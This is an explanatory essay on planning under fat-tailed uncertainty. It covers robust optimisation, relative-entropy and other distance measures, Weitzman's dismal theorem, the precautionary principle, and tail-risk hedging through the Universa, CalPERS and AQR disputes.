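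In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a smaller set. The planner chooses a number, Γ, and protects against any Γ of the n uncertain quantities reaching their worst values together while the others stay at their averages. With Γ at 30, the gas company reserves 1,150 units. If the factories' demands vary independently and symmetrically around the average, the probability that total demand exceeds this level is at most e^(−Γ²/2n), or 1.1 per cent. The company needs to know nothing else about the distributions.

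Bertsimas and Sim called the value lost to protection the *price of robustness*. They measured it in a problem of packing 200 items of uncertain weight. Limiting the chance of an overload to about 0.6 per cent reduced the value of the packed items by 1.5 per cent, while complete protection reduced it by 5.5 per cent.

Most of the saving comes from assuming independence. If a cold spell makes all 100 factories use 15 units on the same day, the company is 350 units short. A planner who suspects a common cause, like the cold in Texas, has to add it to the set explicitly.

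### Every distribution near the model

*Distributionally robust* optimisation applies the same idea to whole distributions. The planner starts with a model, considers every distribution within some distance of it, and picks the design with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

A common distance is *relative entropy*, the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under the alternative distribution and its probability under the model. The average is weighted by the alternative's probabilities, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. The earlier trading firm's model is a normal distribution of daily losses with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. An alternative with a mean loss of $100,000 and the same standard deviation has a relative entropy of 0.005. The firm would need about two and a half years of daily results to have an 80 per cent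 chance of detecting the difference, so it has good reason to consider that alternative.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted this approach from control theory. In their version, an imaginary opponent picks the distribution that does most harm but pays a penalty of λ for each unit of relative entropy. If L is the loss, the worst case after subtracting the penalty is

λ × ln E[e^(L/λ)]

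where E is the average under the original model. If λ is $10 million, the opponent raises the trading firm's mean loss by $100,000 and pays a penalty of $50,000, so the firm adds $50,000 a day to its expected loss. A lower λ means that the firm trusts its model less.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a planner who has several models and fears that none of them is right. The planner firmly prefers one option to another only if it scores better whichever model is the starting point. When the models disagree, the planner compares the options by their lowest scores. Setting λ to infinity removes the fear that all the models are wrong and leaves only the doubt about which one is correct. Separating the two is useful because collecting more models addresses the doubt but may do nothing about an error they all share.

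Relative entropy cannot help with an event that the model gives zero probability, because the penalty is infinite for any alternative model that gives the event a positive probability. The levee planner who treated the highest recorded flood as the limit would get no extra protection against higher floods, however low λ was.

### Why a power law defeats the penalty

The method also fails when losses have a power-law tail under the model. e^(L/λ) grows faster than any power of L, while the chance of a loss larger than L falls only as a power of L, so its average is infinite for every λ. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on relative entropy does not help.

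This is because the opponent can make extremely large losses slightly more likely while using little relative entropy. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 3 and a minimum of 1, so the expected loss is 1.5. The table shows what happens if the opponent is allowed a relative entropy of 0.01 and uses all of it to make losses above a chosen level more likely.

| Losses that become more likely | Probability added | New expected loss |
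|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 0.16% | 1.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 0.08% | 2.7 |
| Above 1 million | 0.03% | 465 |
| Above 1 billion | 0.02% | 285,000 |

The expected loss has no upper limit. Data cannot rule these alternatives out either, since a record of 100 losses has only a 3 per cent chance of including one of the added losses above 1 million. (The usual penalty in training language models is also a relative entropy, and it fails on fat-tailed scores for the same reason.)

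The theory of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues avoids infinite losses by assuming that each option has a finite number of possible outcomes. A planner can also avoid them by setting a maximum loss, but the answer may then depend mostly on that maximum.

### Other distances

The *chi-squared* distance averages the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two probabilities, so large increases in small probabilities add much more to it. If the distance is at most r, the expected loss can rise by no more than √r standard deviations. In the Pareto example, when r is 0.01, the expected loss can rise from 1.50 to at most 1.59.

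That reassuring figure comes from an assumption about the tail. Under this distance, every Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1.5 or less is infinitely far from a model with an alpha of 3, so the planner has excluded it in advance. *On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (2017) notes that researchers have used a related distance, the Rényi divergence, for heavy-tailed models. Using it also requires a limit on how much fatter the true tail can be than the model's, or the worst case would again be infinite.

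A *transport* distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. It lets the levee planner consider floods above the record, because moving some probability from just below the old mark to just above it adds little to the distance. But it can fail when damage grows faster than the rise in water. With a limit of 0.1 metres, an opponent can raise the water by 1 metre in 10 per cent of years or by 10 metres in 1 per cent. If damage is proportional to the rise, both do the same average damage. If damage grows with the square of the rise, the second does ten times as much, and rarer, larger floods do still more.

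| Distance | Can it include events the model rules out? | Worst-case expected loss if the model has a power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | No | Always infinite |
| Chi-squared | No | Finite if alpha is above 2 |
| Transport | Yes | Finite if alpha is above 1 and the loss grows no faster than the shock |

For small errors and bounded losses, the choice among chi-squared, relative entropy and similar distances matters less. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the worst case is then roughly the expected loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This is easy to calculate, but a standard deviation estimated from a record without disasters doesn't account for them either.

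Amine Bennouna and Bart Van Parys found in 2025 that the best method depends on how fast the planner wants the chance of an unpleasant surprise to shrink as data accumulate. If the chance should shrink exponentially, a method based on relative entropy is best. If it can shrink more slowly, a penalty on variance is best, and if it must shrink faster, the planner should protect against every possibility in a fixed set. Their result helps planners use data efficiently, but planners cannot learn how often a disaster happens from data that contain no trace of it, whichever method they use.

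### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman found a similar infinity in the economics of climate change. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The poorer people are in the future, the more that unit is worth. In his model its value is c^(−η), where c is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

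Weitzman then supposed that the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed but that people have to estimate its spread from limited data. As with the uncertain standard deviation earlier, this can turn a normal distribution into a Student t. The value of the extra unit is an average of e^(−η ln c), the same kind of exponential average as in Hansen and Sargent's formula, and it is infinite under the Student t. This result is called the *dismal theorem*. Taken literally, it implies that people should give up almost everything now to protect the future.

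William Nordhaus, whose models of climate and the economy Weitzman was criticising, replied that the theorem holds only if very low consumption is likely enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If η is 2, for example, the average value of an extra unit is finite as long as each further halving of consumption is less than a quarter as likely as the one before. Nordhaus also pointed out that infinite losses would justify unlimited spending against any tiny chance of extinction, such as an asteroid strike, and nobody behaves that way. In his own simulations, a catastrophe required a combination of a highly sensitive climate, severe damage and a failure to respond.

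Nordhaus was right that the infinity depends on the assumptions. Weitzman accepted that some limit must apply, but answered in 2011 that the choice of limit can determine the result. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that consumption falls to 1 per cent of today's level. With η at 2, this adds 10 to the average value of the extra unit. If consumption falls to 0.1 per cent instead, it adds 1,000. Economists cannot determine from data which figure to use. The theorem is therefore better evidence that some cost-benefit results are unreliable than that climate policy deserves unlimited money.

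Evidence about the hazard can narrow the range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would very likely cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming. On that estimate, extreme warming is less likely than Weitzman's rough figures suggested, but the estimate is little help in judging how much damage such warming would do.

### Precaution against ruin

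Some people respond to such uncertainty by refusing some risks outright. The *precautionary principle* puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action suspected of causing severe public harm. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) want to reserve it for actions that could cause irreversible global ruin, such as human extinction, and leave local or recoverable harm to ordinary risk management.

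They argue that a small chance of ruin may look acceptable once but becomes large when repeated. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined, and further repetition brings that chance closer to certainty. This assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If each exposure is half as risky as the last, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 5,000, so a society that learns to make a technology safer can keep using it without eventual ruin becoming certain.

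Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about a scientific model are a reason for more caution, because greater uncertainty makes ruin more likely. They say that someone who distrusts climate models should worry more about emissions, since the models could be wrong in either direction and only one direction leads to ruin.

They judge a new technology by whether its harm can spread. They accept small amounts of nuclear power because an accident does local damage that experts have studied closely. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because the crops can cross with wild plants and farmers grow them as single varieties over huge areas. They also accept vaccines and antibiotics, as long as any harm stays local.

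The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids risky actions would also forbid the precautions. For instance, banning genetically modified crops could worsen hunger. Taleb and colleagues call this argument deceitful and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad policy, noting that the United States turned more than 40 per cent of its maize into ethanol, and they prefer vitamin supplements to "golden rice", a crop modified to supply vitamin A. More generally, they favour removing a source of danger over adding a new intervention, which may have its own side effects.

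This answers Sunstein when a safe alternative exists, but not when every option carries some risk of ruin, as both deflecting an asteroid and leaving it alone might. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. But if both options have infinite expected harm, planners can't choose between them this way and have to go back to estimating which is less likely to end in ruin.

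Critics also ask where the precautionary principle should stop applying, since a determined opponent can imagine a path from almost anything to global ruin. Taleb and colleagues reply that nature has survived trillions of small variations, so crossing the road or scratching one's nose is safe enough. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only look back on a past they survived, however high the risk was. The reply also leaves the hardest cases open, such as nuclear power. Taleb and colleagues write that large amounts of it might fall under the principle and that "direct analysis" should find the limit, but such analysis requires the kind of risk estimate that the principle was meant to replace.

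A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that eating genetically modified crops is riskier than eating conventional food. Taleb and colleagues would say that past safety proves little, and they are right about rare disasters, because thirty years without one are still compatible with a yearly risk of up to 9.5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Stronger evidence has to come from biology. Yet they dismiss the demand for biological expertise by saying that nobody needs a carpenter to work out the odds at roulette. The comparison is poor because everyone knows how a roulette wheel works, while it takes biologists to judge whether a modified plant can cause worldwide harm.

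### Capping the loss

Most risks are neither global nor irreversible, and refusing them all would give up their benefits. For these risks, Taleb recommends a *barbell*, which combines extreme safety with small, risky bets and avoids everything in between. The investor in Taleb and Douady's example keeps 80 per cent of a portfolio in safe assets and could put the rest into ventures that might fail completely or return many times their cost. The investor can lose at most that 20 per cent, whatever distribution the ventures follow, so the worst case is no longer infinite.

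The cap on losses covers only one round, so an investor who restores the original split every year and loses every bet will have less than half the money left after four years. The safe part must also be safe in fact, and before 2008 many investors would have put AAA mortgage securities there. The barbell also does not ensure that the risky bets are worth their price. If other investors like long shots too, they may push that price above the average payoff.

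Insurance also caps a loss and raises the same question of price. Shareholders can insure against a market crash by buying put options that let them sell their shares at a set price far below today's. These options cost little and usually expire worthless, but they can pay many times their price in a crash. The best-known seller of this protection is Universa Investments, which Taleb advises and his former business partner Mark Spitznagel founded.

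### What a 3,612 per cent return means

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Universa's fund returned 3,612 per cent, bringing its gain for the year so far to 4,144 per cent. These figures come from Spitznagel's own letter to investors, reported in Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020).

Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* explains that Universa divides its profit by the capital needed to hold the options during the period, not by the assets it protects. The 3,612% return therefore does not mean that clients multiplied their savings by 37. The same return on the roughly $6 billion that Universa then listed as assets would have been an impossible $217 billion. Universa says the measure suits its unusual business, but seven of eight tail-risk managers interviewed said they used a more conventional one.

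The effect on a whole portfolio is more informative. Segal (2020), in *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World*, cites a client letter describing a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33 per cent in Universa's strategy and the rest in the S&P 500. The portfolio gained 0.4 per cent in March 2020, while the index fell 12.4 per cent. This is excellent protection, but it implies that the money in Universa's strategy returned about 370 per cent, a tenth of the headline figure.

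According to the same letter, the hypothetical portfolio had gained 11.5 per cent a year since March 2008, compared with 7.9 per cent for the index. A letter of January 2023 put the gains at 11.8 per cent a year for a portfolio with 2 per cent in Universa and 9.6 per cent for the index. If a typical client did as well, the insurance more than paid for itself. But these are the seller's figures, and they assume that clients top up the hedge every quarter after losses and move its profits into shares. A client who stopped paying premiums before the crash would have done much worse.

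### The pension fund that stopped paying

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, hired Universa and a second firm, LongTail Alpha, in 2017 to protect it against a market crash. It decided in October 2019 to end both programmes, and Universa had closed its positions by January 2020, weeks before the market crashed. Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* reported that the fund had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars for the protection. The LongTail hedge lasted long enough to pay out several hundred million dollars, according to Bloomberg, or perhaps $150 million to $175 million, according to Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS’ Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind*.

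The missed payout was small compared with the fund's losses. Financial Advisor's *CalPERS Forfeited A $1 Billion Payday By Scrapping Market Hedge* puts Universa's protection at about $5 billion of the fund's $200 billion in shares, and the whole fund was down $67 billion at one point.

Ben Meng, the chief investment officer, defended the decision at a CalPERS committee meeting that April. He said the hedges cost 3 to 5 per cent of the protected amount each year, more than half of the 6 to 7 per cent the fund expected shares to earn. He also said the options market was too small to protect so large a fund. CalPERS had instead moved money into long-term US government bonds and a less volatile selection of shares, which he said had reduced its losses by more than $11 billion. He warned against judging a decision by its result, which is fair, since cancelling fire insurance can be sensible even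 if the house later burns down.

Universa disputed the cost. In Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's*, Universa's chief operating officer put it at 1 to 1.5 per cent a year while CalPERS was a client. Taleb added that the alternatives had cost CalPERS about $30 billion in missed gains in earlier years, an estimate he called a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". Meng had an interest in defending his decision, and Taleb and Universa had an interest in selling the product.

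Whether the insurance is worth buying depends largely on its cost. A payout of $1 billion on $5 billion of shares is 20 per cent of the protected amount. The table shows how often a crash that produces this payout must happen for the insurance to break even, ignoring interest.

| Yearly cost, as a share of the protected amount | Source of the figure | Break-even frequency of such a crash |
|---|---|---|
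| 1 to 1.5% | Universa, 2020 | Every 13 to 20 years |
| 1.7% | Universa's sales pitch, as described to Bloomberg in 2023 | Every 12 years |
| 3 to 5% | CalPERS, 2020 | Every 4 to 7 years |

CalPERS's accounts allow a rough check. Meng said the hedges cost 0.07 per cent of the total fund in the year to June 2019. On about $370 billion, that is roughly $260 million, or 5 per cent of the $5 billion Universa protected at its peak. The true percentage may be lower, because the $5 billion excludes the amount LongTail protected, which is not public. The year was also fairly calm, and insurance normally loses money in calm years.

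A hedge that doesn't break even can still be worth buying for the cash it provides in a crash. CalPERS had to sell shares near the bottom of the market in 2008 and 2009, and cash from a hedge would have spared it some of those sales. Meng argued that better cash management had since removed the need for such sales. Expensive insurance may greatly help an investor whose lenders can demand money during a crash, but it does little for one who can wait for prices to recover.

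### Rival forms of protection

AQR, an investment firm that sells competing strategies, has criticised crash insurance for years. According to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return*, AQR's researchers found that put options did best in short crashes but fell behind other strategies in bad periods lasting more than about three years, because investors had to keep buying new options. In *Tail Risk Hedging*, AQR prefers *trend following*, which means buying assets that have been rising and betting against those that have been falling. Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020) argued instead that the evidence supported Taleb.

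Trend following and put options suit different disasters. Trend following responds only after prices have been falling for some time, so it may not protect against a sudden crash, while a put option pays only if prices drop far enough before it expires. Share prices fell slowly in 2022, and most tail-risk strategies paid little. Long-term US government bonds, part of the protection that CalPERS had chosen instead, were supposed to offset losses on shares, but they lost almost 30 per cent that year as interest rates rose.

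In *Rebuffed*, a 2025 AQR paper, Villalon examined 99 funds that use options to limit losses, from January 2020 to January 2025. All of them earned less than the S&P 500, and 86 per cent had a smaller worst fall than the index. But 81 per cent had a larger worst fall than a mix of shares and cash with the same average market exposure as the fund. An investor who wants less risk can often get it more cheaply by owning fewer shares. The finding is weak evidence about Universa, however, because most of these funds sell some options to pay for others and aim to soften moderate losses, not to profit from a crash.

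Share prices fell sharply again in April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs. An investor quoted in Hedgeweek's *Black Swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator* said Universa had gained 100 per cent. If that figure is a return on the money set aside, putting 2 per cent of a portfolio in the strategy would have added about 2 percentage points to the portfolio's return. Hedgeweek's *AQR's quant funds deliver strong returns amid volatility in 2025* reported that one of AQR's trend-following strategies returned 18.6 per cent over the whole year, while an index of such funds rose only 2.5 per cent. For an investor who chose trend following for protection, the return that year therefore depended heavily on the manager.
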